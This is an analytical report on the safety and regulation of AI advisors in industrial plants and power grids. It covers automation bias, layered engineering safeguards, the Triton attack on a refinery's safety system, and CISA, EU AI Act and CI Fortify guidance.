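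Forced delays have shown some promise outside industry. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had people choose healthier ingredients for meals, and tested a 30-second wait for the AI's answer along with two other designs that made people think first. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them less. At 20 recommendations a day, a two-minute delay would take up 40 minutes of an operator's day, which may be acceptable for routine setpoints. It would be a poor idea for the Port Arthur refinery's steam warnings, which leave operators only minutes to act. A delay also doesn't guarantee that operators check the advice, since one with an alarm flood on another screen will probably spend the time on that.

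Explanations would be more useful if they gave operators something to check. Bye distinguishes explaining the reasons for a conclusion from explaining how the model works internally, which he does not expect from AI. An operator told to "raise the pressure because the downstream valve is open" can test that reason by checking the valve, whereas a confidence score of 94 percent includes no reason to test.

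Bye also suggests, as a "wild idea", that a language model could mix bad advice with good to keep operators alert. This would directly address the problem of rare errors by making operators see them more often. But Bainbridge had already warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would then stop trusting it. In a live plant, somebody might also follow the bad advice.

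Planting errors in the advice would be safer in a training simulator, and would let a plant measure its own catch rate instead of relying on one measured in radiologists. If the true rate were around 60 percent, the plant would need roughly 90 planted errors, spread over its crews, to estimate the rate to within ten percentage points. The estimate would probably still be too high, because operators in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

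## What limits the harm when an operator acts on bad advice?

Engineers who design industrial plants assume that operators, sensors and controllers will sometimes be wrong. They add safeguards that respond to the state of the process, whatever caused the mistake. A safeguard against a mistyped pressure therefore also works against a bad recommendation from an AI advisor.

### One wrong setpoint

In a made-up example, an advisor recommends raising the target pressure at a pumping station from 55 to 65 bar, and the operator enters the new value. The advisor has no data about a maintenance crew that will close a valve further down the pipeline that afternoon. While oil flows, friction lowers the pressure along the pipeline. Once the valve closes and the flow stops, the oil in a valley 200 metres below the station is under the full station pressure plus about 17 bar from the weight of the oil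 above it. The total is 82 bar, which exceeds the pipe's limit of 80, whereas the old setpoint would have produced 72.

| Safeguard | What it does | Why it might not help |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted range in the control software | Rejects any target outside 50 to 65 bar | 65 bar is within the range |
| Interlock | Keeps the valve's motor from closing it while the pump runs | The crew closes the valve by hand |
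| Alarm at 74 bar | Warns the operator about the pressure in the valley | The operator misses or misreads it |
| Safety instrumented system (SIS) at 77 bar | Stops the pump | It has a fault that nobody has found |
| Relief valve at 80 bar | Opens and lets oil out into a tank | It has stuck or clogged |

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes interlocks from trips. An interlock prevents an action that could create a hazard, while a trip acts once the process passes a safe limit. The SIS in the example performs a trip. Electrical equipment has protective relays, which measure current or voltage and open a breaker when a line or transformer is in danger.

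A relief valve is much simpler. A spring typically holds it shut until the oil pushes hard enough to open it. It needs no network, software or electricity, so no message can keep it closed, although a person could still block it by hand or neglect to test it.

The alarm depends on the operator, and HSE typically assumes that an operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the figure might fall to one in a hundred. Even one in ten could be optimistic for an operator who has just followed bad advice and then asks the same advisor what the alarm means. The advisor at the Port Arthur refinery already suggests responses to alarms. If an advisor still lacks the information that the valve is closed, it could give bad advice again, and the operator's response would then not be a separate safeguard.

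### Why the layers have to be independent

If the alarm and operator together fail one time in ten, and the SIS fails one time in a hundred, both protections should fail in one emergency out of 1,000, assuming the failures are unrelated. But if the alarm and the SIS share a pressure sensor, and the SIS only ever fails because of that sensor, the alarm will be silent every time the SIS fails. Both protections will then fail in one emergency out of 100, ten times as often.

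The main standard for safety instrumented systems (SIS) in refineries, chemical plants and similar sites is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61511. Its first edition (IEC, 2003) required designers to check that the chance of a single cause disabling several layers of protection was low enough. It gave the example of material that plugs relief valves and might also plug the SIS's sensors. The ordinary control system had to be separate enough from the SIS that it could not compromise the SIS, unless the control system itself met the standard.

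The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level. A function at level 1 cuts the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and each further level multiplies that by ten, up to level 4, though the standard advises designers to avoid needing level 4. An ordinary control system that does not meet the standard is credited with cutting the risk by a factor of less than 10, however well it is built, partly because it may have caused the emergency. A safety assessment would therefore credit the permitted range in the pipeline's control software with little risk reduction.

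The edition of IEC 61511 in force dates from 2016 and was amended in 2017 (IEC, 2026). The subjects that changed between the editions include limits on counting ordinary control as protection and requirements on security risks (IEC, 2020). IEC 61511 is not a law, but following it helps a company in liability cases, according to IEN Europe's *The World of Functional Safety Standards*. HSE includes the second edition in its list of technical standards.

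Installing an AI advisor can weaken this protection even if the SIS itself is unchanged. Engineers base the required reliability of a SIS partly on how often they expect the process to need it. An advisor that saves money by moving the process closer to its limits may cause more emergencies. If the process needed the SIS once a year instead of once in ten years, the SIS would fail to prevent an accident ten times as often, even though it was as reliable as before. The 2003 edition required engineers to record the expected number of emergencies and any credit they took for human intervention. When a plant starts using an advisor, its engineers should check whether those assumptions still hold.

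### Surviving the loss of any one element

Grids have an additional safeguard, the N-1 criterion, which requires that a grid be able to lose any single element, such as a line, transformer or generator, without the failure spreading. For example, if two parallel lines can each carry 100 megawatts and each is carrying 60, the failure of one would leave the other carrying 120. Operators who find this in a simulation must reduce the flow beforehand or have another way to deal with the overload.

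If operators act on bad advice and switch off the wrong line, a grid that met the criterion should survive. It may not survive a second loss, so the operators have to restore the margin. American standards require them to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes (NERC, 2017).

In the blackout of September 8, 2011, in the American Southwest and Mexico, operators wrongly believed they had this margin. Mirheydar (2012), in *September 8, 2011 Pacific Southwest Blackout Causes and Recommendations*, describes how a single high-voltage line failed during maintenance work. Within 11 minutes, 2.7 million customers had lost power. The same line had failed two months earlier without causing a blackout, and the grid should have survived losing it again. FERC and NERC (2012) found that the system was not in a secure N-1 state that day. Several operators' models left out important parts of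 their neighbours' networks and lower-voltage equipment, so their studies did not predict what losing the line would do.

Advice based on the control room's grid model can pass an N-1 check, which tests whether the grid can withstand the loss of a component, and still be wrong. For example, an error in the grid models behind TenneT's GridOptions could affect both its recommendations and its N-1 check.

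Unlike a relief valve on a pipe, a protective relay on a grid can shift load onto other equipment. One utility had set its relays to disconnect two transformers at 127 percent of their normal rating, not far above the 110 percent they could carry in an emergency. The relays protected the transformers, but operators had too little time to reduce the load, and the power moved to other equipment that was already under strain. Shutting equipment down protects it and the people nearby, but customers may still lose their supply.

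The N-1 criterion also covers only some kinds of failure. *Operating Security Standards* (2026), from Northern Ireland's grid operator SONI, counts the loss of a single circuit, transformer or large customer as an ordinary contingency. By contrast, ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, to many interacting factors, including gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected. The collapse took about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation, so nobody could have waited for the next half-hourly assessment.

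### Google's checks before an action

Google's cooling system has safeguards against bad actions by the AI itself. Gamble and Gao list eight, which Google added when it moved from advice to direct control. The AI estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. It then checks its choice in the cloud against safety constraints that the data centre's operators defined. When the instruction reaches the data centre, the local control system checks it again against its own constraints.

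Google also monitors the system continuously and keeps the cloud and the data centre in constant communication. If the AI breaks a safety constraint, the controls automatically and gradually switch to a neutral state. The site's ordinary rules remain available as a backup, and operators can override the AI at any time.

The local check is the most valuable of these for an industrial plant because it does not depend on the cloud system working properly. But it is only as good as its list of constraints. Gamble and Gao do not report how often each safeguard stopped an action, or whether different people wrote the two lists. If the same engineers wrote both lists, they may have left the same hazard out of both.

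The later trials in commercial buildings show how hard it is to write such a list. Luo and colleagues worked with 59 constraints on what the AI could do and 24 on what the sensors should read afterwards. They found that a facility manager could easily tell whether a situation broke a rule, but had great difficulty listing all the rules in advance. Some combinations of constraints left the AI with no permitted action. Others were so tight that the usual controller broke them too.

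A permitted action could still lead to a forbidden temperature later, so the AI also had to predict the sensor readings. It added a margin for its uncertainty and discarded any action that might break a limit. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, it handed control back to the ordinary system when it found no safe action.

The AI estimated its uncertainty by comparing the predictions of several neural networks. This works well for detecting unfamiliar conditions, because networks that have seen few similar cases tend to disagree. It would not catch a mistake that all the networks had learned from the same data. Drifting sensors could cause such a mistake, and Luo and colleagues found that temperature sensors did drift over time, although the AI learned to correct for some of this.

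A plant could use most of these safeguards with an advisor that sends no commands. The supplier could remove forbidden and low-confidence recommendations before an operator sees them, and the control software could check the value the operator enters. The return to ordinary control is harder to adapt, because Google's system switches to a working set of rules and an advisor has none to switch to. When an advisor has no safe recommendation, it should display that plainly instead of going blank.

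### Triton reaches the safety system

In 2017, attackers reached the safety system at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. According to E&E News, they got into the company's office computers through a poorly configured firewall. They then moved into the OT network and installed malware, later called Triton, on the controllers meant to shut the plant down in an emergency.

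One Saturday evening in June, a safety controller stopped part of the plant for no apparent reason. Specialists from Schneider Electric, which made the controller, tested it and found nothing very unusual. CyberScoop reports that the investigation looked for mechanical and engineering causes, but not for an intruder, and concluded that the equipment had malfunctioned. As at Natanz and the Polish heat plant, staff had an ordinary explanation for what they saw.

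On August 4, two emergency shutdown systems took part of the complex offline. The control room staff again saw nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant. This time, investigators found the malware and established that the attackers had compromised at least six safety controllers. Each of the two outages lasted about a week.

E&E News describes the August shutdown as a last attempt to prevent a gas release and explosion, but other accounts point to a fault in the malware rather than danger in the process. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment alleging that the attackers designed Triton to stop the safety systems from working while everything appeared normal, but that it instead caused a fault that led to both shutdowns. The security company FireEye, which published the first public analysis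 of Triton, also judged with moderate confidence that the attackers had stopped the plant inadvertently, according to Security Affairs. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) says that the safety system began a safe shutdown when a check of its code failed.

The safety system responded to the fault as intended. Under IEC 61511, when a safety instrumented system detects a dangerous fault in itself, either it or the staff must bring the process to a safe state, or the plant must stay safe by other means during repairs. But the plant was also lucky that the attackers made a mistake. If Triton had worked, the plant could have kept running without a working emergency shutdown, and the staff would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

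A disabled safety system leads to an accident only if something else goes wrong. The attackers could probably have caused that second failure too, because investigators concluded that they had also breached the ordinary control system. They had reached both systems by the same route through the network. FireEye later found the same group at another industrial site, according to Computer Weekly's *Triton industrial malware group still active researchers warn*.

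The last layer should therefore be separate from the network that could cause the emergency, but plants have increasingly been connecting the two. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from an industry group, describes designs ranging from an SIS with no connection to the control system, which the group calls a "legacy concept", to an SIS that runs on the same controller. Designs with separate controllers on a shared network were becoming more common. The group warns that cyber risk rises with integration. But the manufacturers of integrated designs address shared failures explicitly, typically by building in differences in hardware or software, and outside certifiers attest to this. A plant that buys the two systems from different suppliers gets only implicit assurance, because different teams probably designed them.

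The SIS should also be separate from the advisor, and a network barrier provides only part of that separation. The advisor should be unable to change the SIS, even if the advisor runs on the control system. The SIS should have its own sensors. Engineers should not raise a trip limit or switch off a safety function just because the advisor recommends it. The advisor can still receive readings from the SIS through a one-way link. IEC 61511 allows the two systems to exchange operating information if this does not compromise safety.

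A person with authority to bypass the SIS could have the effect that Triton's creators wanted, without any malware.

### Harm that stays within the limits

Most of these safeguards act when a measurement crosses a limit, so they miss harm that builds up within the limits. An advisor trying to save energy over the next hour might recommend starting and stopping a pump many times a day. Each start would be within the rules, but the pump would wear out early. Luo and colleagues met a related problem in their trials. The building managers wanted to balance the use of several chillers over weeks, a much longer period than the AI's other decisions covered, so the team kept that choice out of the AI's control.

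The concern that an AI advisor could wear out industrial equipment rests on reasoning, because publicly documented cases are hard to find. Stuxnet wore out centrifuges in a way that resembled ordinary breakdowns, but it did so through sabotage rather than bad advice. A plant could limit the number of equipment starts per day and compare repair rates before and after it installed the advisor. The comparison would take a long time, because chillers also lose performance over months or years as dirt and scale build up.

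Advice can also use up a safety margin without breaking a limit. A pipeline that runs at 64 bar instead of 58 may work normally until a valve closes and the pressure surges. Operators have lost such margins without AI, as happened in the 2011 blackout. It is reasonable to infer that an AI advisor could cause the same loss, particularly if its developers reward it for savings and not for the margin it leaves.

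Bad maintenance scheduling is harder to notice because it can disable the safeguards themselves. A relief valve that has stuck shut looks exactly like one that works. HSE warns that where a safety system has little automatic fault detection, its reliability depends critically on how often staff test it. For a simple device, the average chance that it has failed without anyone noticing is roughly

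chance of hidden failure = failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2

If a valve has a 2 percent chance of failing each year and staff test it annually, it will be out of action about 1 percent of the time. If staff follow an advisor's recommendation to test it every four years to avoid interrupting production, that rises to about 4 percent, with no pressure change or alarm to warn them. AI tools already help schedule heater cleaning at Port Arthur and review maintenance requests in California, but there is no known failure of this kind in either case, so the danger is still inferred from reasoning. The simplest precaution is to keep the advisor from handling test dates for safety equipment.

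The last kind of harm comes from many sites using the same model. Suppose 50 power plants follow AI advice and each receives a seriously wrong recommendation on 2 percent of days. If the errors are unrelated, an average of one plant is affected per day, and ten would almost never be affected at once. If all 50 use one model that makes the same mistake everywhere, all of them are affected on 2 percent of days and none on the others. The average is the same, but a grid that can survive the loss of any one plant may fail if it loses all 50 at once.

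In 2011, grid operators suffered from shared errors in conventional software because several of them had similar gaps in their models. No comparable public case exists of one AI advisor misleading many industrial sites, so that risk is still inferred from reasoning. How serious it is depends on what the sites share. Luo and colleagues used the same algorithm in both buildings, but the AI learned from each facility's own data, which should make identical mistakes less likely than if one trained model served every site.

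A supplier can reduce the danger by sending each update to one or two plants first and waiting before sending it to the rest. A grid operator could also treat all the plants that follow one advisor as a single element in its N-1 studies, but it would first have to find out which plants those are.

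## What do governments ask of plants that use AI advice?

Governments have mostly advised plants on how to use AI and imposed few binding rules. CISA and eight other American and foreign agencies published the most specific advice on December 3, 2025. The EU has a binding law on AI, but its main rules for infrastructure do not apply until December 2027 and may leave out most advisors. In separate guidance from 2025 and 2026, governments ask operators to prepare to run their most important systems with no outside connections, which for many plants would mean running them without an AI advisor.

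### The nine agencies' guidance

The agencies want plants to send data out to an AI system instead of letting the system in to collect it. CISA calls this a push-based architecture, which is meant to keep the AI from becoming a permanent route into the control network. When data must reach the business network, the agencies recommend one-way transfers through a staging server that keeps records. An outward data diode would meet this advice. An ordinary firewall that allows only outbound connections might also meet it, but it gives weaker protection.

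To limit the AI's influence on the process, the agencies also advise against letting it actively control equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. For AI that only recommends, they suggest using the plant's existing change management process, in which engineers review and record a change before anyone makes it. This would work well for a recommendation to overhaul a generator next month, but it would be far too slow for Port Arthur's steam warnings, and the guidance does not describe a faster review.

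In the guidance's firmest statement, the agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because these models can make up plausible but false answers. What counts as making a safety decision is less clear. An operator might ask a language model what an alarm means, accept its explanation and leave a pump running. Although the operator formally made that decision, the model may have determined it. The agencies also warn about false information reaching decision makers, so a cautious plant would keep language models out of such cases too.

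Much of the guidance covers what plants should demand from suppliers. Some control equipment now comes with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work, so a routine equipment replacement could give a plant both an AI advisor and a new outside connection. The agencies tell buyers to ask where the models run, whether the product can work without constant access to the supplier's cloud, and whether the operator can switch the AI features off. They also want suppliers to tell customers about any sign that the AI can give improper advice. Such warnings would be especially valuable where many plants use the same model.

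Operators should also know what share of the AI's warnings are likely to be false. In a made-up example, 1 generator in 100 is developing a fault in any given month. A model flags 90 percent of the faulty generators and wrongly flags 5 percent of the healthy ones. In 1,000 monthly checks, it would give 9 correct warnings and about 50 false ones, so staff who followed up a warning would find nothing wrong about five times in six. They could easily conclude that the model was useless, although it had caught nine of the ten faults.

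The guidance is voluntary and does not override existing law. The agencies drew on contributions from BP and from several companies that sell network or security products, including Cisco, Darktrace and Palo Alto Networks. The NSA (2025), the American signals intelligence agency, tells operators in its own summary to add AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

### Reviewers who lose their skills

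The agencies rely on human oversight to detect the AI's errors, and say that it also keeps people trained for emergencies. But they warn that using AI may make operators worse at catching errors. According to CISA, staff who depend heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may miss critical safety information if the AI misses it.

Both statements can be true, depending on how operators oversee the advisor. Operators get practice if they work out each setpoint before looking at the advisor's recommendation, but not if they just read the recommendation and type it in. A plant therefore can't assume that oversight keeps its operators trained just because they approve every change.

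To keep people capable, the agencies want plants to train staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses, and to know what to do when the output is wrong. They also encourage operators to ask for explanations of the AI's reasoning, but call it an open question whether current explanation techniques are good enough for industrial use.

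The guidance also includes safeguards that work when the reviewer fails. Plants should set safe operating limits in advance, decide how poor the AI's performance must be before they return to a system without it, and add the AI's possible failures to their safety procedures. These measures make the guidance more coherent than if it relied only on operator approval. But one of the fallbacks is manual operation, which again requires the skills that the agencies expect to erode. Where ordinary automation can take over, it is probably the better fallback.

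In the guidance, governments ask plants to log the AI's inputs and outputs, give the AI its own identity in the logs, and track its performance, but not to measure how often operators catch wrong advice. In a fictional example, a company that wants AI to predict generator failures sets targets of 25 percent less downtime and 15 percent lower maintenance costs, and requires false alarms to be rare. It sets no target for how many bad recommendations its maintenance staff should reject, so it could meet all its goals without learning whether they were checking the AI's advice.

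The agencies could hardly have set one catch rate for every industry, but they could have told each plant to choose and test its own. Without such a test, a "human in the loop" requirement establishes who takes the final action but gives little indication of how much protection that person provides.

Some engineers want firmer limits. The International Society of Automation (2025), a professional body, has proposed "bright-line criteria" to help regulators decide which uses of AI in industrial control are acceptable. A clear rule is easier to enforce than a general duty of oversight. But if regulators allowed AI to advise and banned it from controlling equipment, a plant whose operators carry out every recommendation would still comply.

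### Is an advisor a safety component under EU law?

The EU AI Act is binding and sets extra requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers of these systems must assess and reduce risks and make human oversight possible. Article 14 also requires them to enable the people overseeing the systems to stay aware of automation bias, but this duty does not apply to AI advisors outside the high-risk category.

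These rules are not yet in force for infrastructure. The EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new date as December 2, 2027. The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, which covers suppliers' quality management.

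Advisors that plants install before the deadline may stay outside the rules long after it. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that the Act will not cover high-risk systems already in use by the deadline unless their design changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. Suppliers that often retrain their models will have to decide whether a new version counts as a significant change.

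For most advisors, the more important question is whether the Act will ever treat them as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, interpret "safety component" narrowly, as AI that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. They exclude systems that merely inform, support or optimise, and a member state must have formally designated the operator as critical. The draft gives examples for each kind of infrastructure.

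| What the AI does | High-risk? | The Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors water pressure as a sensor | Yes | It is a safety component in drinking water supply |
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports decisions on critical functions |
| Warns a grid control room of a coming outage | No | It is one precaution among several and does not act by itself |
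| Forecasts demand to optimise the grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes | No | There is no direct link between the system and potential harm |
| Predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline | No | Existing safety systems work independently |

The second and third examples are hard to tell apart, since in both the AI spots trouble on the grid and a person decides what to do. The Commission argues that a wrong outage warning causes no outage. But an operator might respond to a false warning by switching loads and overload another line. The AI could also fail to warn of a real outage, and operators might take the lack of a warning to mean the grid is fine, as FirstEnergy's operators did in 2003 when their alarms failed.

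The European Commission accepts that a malfunction in the imbalance forecast could mislead people inside and outside the company, affect the stability of the grid and cause problems with the electricity supply, but it still finds no direct link to harm. In this example, the Commission apparently does not count an effect as direct if it passes through somebody's decision, which would exclude most of an AI advisor's influence.

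Yet under the same guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system's purpose makes it high-risk, so a supplier can't escape the category simply by requiring a person to approve the output. This principle is sensible but hard to reconcile with the electricity examples, where the operator's role is part of the reason for deciding that the AI has no safety function.

The Commission has a reasonable case for defining "safety component" narrowly. If the term covered every tool that informs an operator, it might have to include weather forecasts, and suppliers would face heavy costs for little benefit. It also makes sense to consider, as the Commission does in its draft, whether an independent backup could prevent the damage. A bad maintenance forecast is less dangerous for a gas pipeline with a working relief valve than for one without. But an AI advisor that schedules the valve's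 tests could weaken that backup.

*High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says the Commission also treats a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health, safety or property, even if the system has no safety purpose. On that reading, an advisor that recommends pipeline pressures might qualify even if its supplier sells it to save energy. But the infrastructure chapter excludes optimisation tools, which suggests the opposite. The status of TenneT's GridOptions is unclear for the same reason, because relieving an overloaded line both saves money and protects the grid.

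Some plants are outside the infrastructure category whatever their AI does. The draft excludes oil pipelines and refineries, so it would not cover a European equivalent of the Port Arthur pilot. It also excludes AI safety components in nuclear energy production, because other EU law and treaties deal with nuclear power, although it could include the ordinary electrical parts of a nuclear plant. From August 2028, AI built into certain regulated products may still be high-risk under a separate part of the Act.

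The Commission may still change these examples. The consultation closed on July 23, and the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* by Secure Privacy, a compliance software company. The final guidelines will not be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the chapter on general principles in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026). Regulators are still likely to start from the guidelines, so a supplier that disagrees will need good reasons.

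### American grid and nuclear regulators

The American grid's security standards apply to an AI advisor much as they do to other software, depending on where it runs and what it connects to. *AI in the Control Room*, from the grid-operator training company HSI, points out that the standards were not written for self-learning or frequently updated AI. A utility therefore has to decide for itself who approves a model, how to check its accuracy against the physics of the grid, and how to track updates.

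NERC has also published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time grid operations. The American Public Power Association reports that it describes rapid growth in research and commercial products as the grid becomes more complex. Unlike NERC's reliability standards, the white paper does not bind utilities. In practice, the existing standards make the utility responsible for the result. If its operators follow bad advice and lose the margin that the N-1 criterion requires, the utility can't blame the software.

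The NRC has gone further in defining degrees of AI involvement, though in a planning document. Its AI strategic plan, issued in 2023 and covering fiscal years through 2027, describes levels from no AI to full autonomy. At one of the middle levels, algorithms make recommendations that could affect a plant's safety, and a person vets them and carries them out, which is almost exactly how an AI advisor works. At the next level, the machine makes the decisions under human supervision. The NRC expects that more autonomous systems may need closer scrutiny.

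A scale like this helps sort products, but its levels depend on who formally makes the decision, so a reactor whose operators accepted every recommendation would stay at the advisory level. The plan prepares the NRC's staff to review AI but sets no requirements for plants, which remain subject to the commission's ordinary safety and security rules.

### Planning to cut every connection

Governments have recently begun asking operators to prepare for isolation, in which a plant disconnects its vital control systems from everything else and keeps running. *CI Fortify* (2025), from the Australian Signals Directorate, asks operators of critical infrastructure to be able to run this way for three months. It also asks them to be able to rebuild those systems completely, in case an attacker is already inside or the usual backups can't be trusted.

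CISA began its own CI Fortify programme about seven months later. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* describes the programme's planning scenario, in which operators can't trust their telephone and internet connections or their suppliers, and attackers already have access to the control network. CISA speaks of operating in isolation for "weeks or months".

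The Australian agency chose three months partly to force companies to confront what they depend on. Its assistant director-general, Heidi Hutchison, says in iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* that a company might manage without its billing system for a week or two, but that three months would have serious effects. She calls full isolation "probably the last measure of resilience", to use after less drastic steps.

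CISA (2026) announced detailed joint instructions on July 28, the day Minnesota disclosed the attacks on its water systems. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) sets out six steps. First, an operator identifies the smallest set of systems that can deliver the critical service. Second, it identifies the customers who most need that service, such as hospitals or military bases, and sets a target for supplying them, in megawatts or gallons of water a day. Third, it groups its systems by how critical and how exposed they are. Fourth, it maps every connection to the vital systems, including those to suppliers, cloud services and neighbouring utilities. Fifth, it builds points where it can separate the vital systems. Sixth, it writes a plan for using those points and tests the plan.

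For full separation, the vital systems can't share switches, servers or storage with the office, and they need their own ways of checking logins, keeping time and restoring backups. An AI model on a server inside the plant might stop working during isolation if it relies on the office network to check logins.

The guidance uses a fictional electricity transmission company as an example of gradual isolation. It does not cover AI advisors, so the effects in the last column are inferences about a company whose advisor runs in the cloud.

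| Stage | What the company cuts off | Likely effect on a cloud-based advisor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote workers' access to OT | The supplier's engineers can't log in to repair the plant's end of the data link |
| 2 | Remote access to OT from the company's own premises | Office staff can't repair it either |
| 3 | All links between OT and other networks | The advisor stops receiving readings |
| 4 | Less important links to other companies' OT | Operators have less outside data against which to check any advice |
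| 5 | Every remaining link | The control room has only its own data |

A plant with an outward data diode might keep sending readings after stage 3, since the guidance says diodes may allow some data to flow during a long isolation. The advisor could then continue making recommendations, which an operator could read on an office computer or hear by telephone. Someone who had taken over the advisor could therefore still influence the process.

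This would defeat much of the purpose of isolation, given CISA's assumption that outside suppliers can't be trusted. The Australian Signals Directorate wants operators to define in advance what triggers each stage. A plant with an AI advisor should also decide at which stage its operators stop following the advice, who gives that order, and what evidence would justify following it again.

### Three months without the advisor

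A company that relies on a cloud service, as TC Energy does, would immediately lose the forecasts. The PLCs would keep holding the last setpoints, so losing the advisor would not by itself stop the process. But demand, weather and equipment change over three months, and someone would have to choose new setpoints.

In the earlier made-up example, an advisor made 20 recommendations a day. Over 90 days, operators would have to make those 1,800 decisions themselves. At ten minutes each, that would take 300 hours, or three hours and 20 minutes a day. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that automated processes that cross the boundary will mostly have to be done by hand, which would add to the operators' work. A control room that had reduced its staff because the advisor saved time would then be short of people.

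A model that runs inside the plant would keep working if the plant were disconnected, but its advice could get worse. It would receive no updates from the supplier, and a model that needs weather forecasts or market prices would lose some of its inputs. The plant might also be running in conditions absent from the model's training data, with some equipment shut down and only critical customers supplied. A local model that had been reliable for years could therefore be least reliable during an emergency, and operators might see no sign of this on its screen.

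Staff could bring in updates on a memory stick, but Stuxnet showed the risk of doing so. The Australian Signals Directorate expects isolated operators to depend on removable media, and notes that the machines they use to scan the media for malware may also miss updates. Leaving a local model alone or switching it off may be safer than continuing to update it by hand, unless it has a serious fault.

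The harder problem, as at Colonial Pipeline, is having enough people who still know how to do the work themselves. Written procedures would help if somebody keeps them up to date and the plant has a copy that doesn't depend on the network. The guidance recommends keeping a printed copy of the isolation plan for the same reason.

### Practice, cost and staffing

There is little public evidence on how well plants would cope. The best-known example comes from Ukraine, where engineers isolated substations by hand during the Russian attacks on the grid in 2015 and 2016, according to iTnews. They had no rehearsed plan. This shows that skilled crews can keep a grid going without its usual controls, but it is much weaker evidence that they could do so for three months, or that crews used to an AI advisor could do it. The American water utilities that ran pumps by hand in July 2026 also did so because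 they had to.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends regular tests that isolate all vital systems together, because testing only some of them may miss a dependency. A test lasting hours or days could reveal that a server needs the office network, but not whether operators could keep choosing good setpoints for weeks or how tired they would get. Published results of a planned three-month isolation exercise are hard to find, as are tests of how control room staff perform after losing an AI advisor.

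Plants could learn more about this cheaply by switching off the advisor at planned times. If a plant with five crews on eight-hour shifts did this for one day a month, each crew would get a practice shift about every seven weeks. Managers could compare energy use, alarms and errors with those on ordinary days. The plant would lose some of the advisor's savings, and a quiet shift is a much easier test than a crisis, but managers would find out early if nobody could run the plant without the advisor.

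Operators have objected mainly to the cost of isolation. Hutchison acknowledges that isolation will require investment and possibly changes to how systems are built. BlackBerry, which sells security software, argues in *What CI Fortify Asks Utilities to Spend* that utilities are wrong to think they need duplicate equipment on standby. That may be right, but it does not answer the objection about staff, who cost money every year and whom a small utility may struggle to recruit at any price. The Australian Signals Directorate accepts that staffing levels are one reason operators may at first fail to achieve complete isolation.

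Another objection is that operators don't know what they would be disconnecting from. A security vendor's executive quoted by longform.social says most of them can't list the outside companies they depend on. The vendor has an interest in saying so, but the undocumented modems at American water utilities suggest the problem is real. AI could make it worse if a supplier adds a cloud-based AI feature to a product the plant already owns.

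Physical isolation is also not feasible for some operators, such as a company that has to use a telephone company's network to reach hundreds of remote sites. The Australian Signals Directorate accepts this, and advises such companies to treat the telephone network as hostile and encrypt everything they send over it. Encryption protects messages between the control room and the sites, but doesn't help if the network fails.

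None of this guidance is binding by itself. The Australian agency cannot enforce its guidance, and Hutchison said another government department would decide whether to make any of it mandatory. The law firm Crowell & Moring's analysis, *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, predicts that the American version will be hard to ignore after an incident. A company that suffered a long outage might have to explain to regulators or a court why it had not prepared. If its plant relied on an AI advisor, they might reasonably ask when the operators had last run a shift without it.
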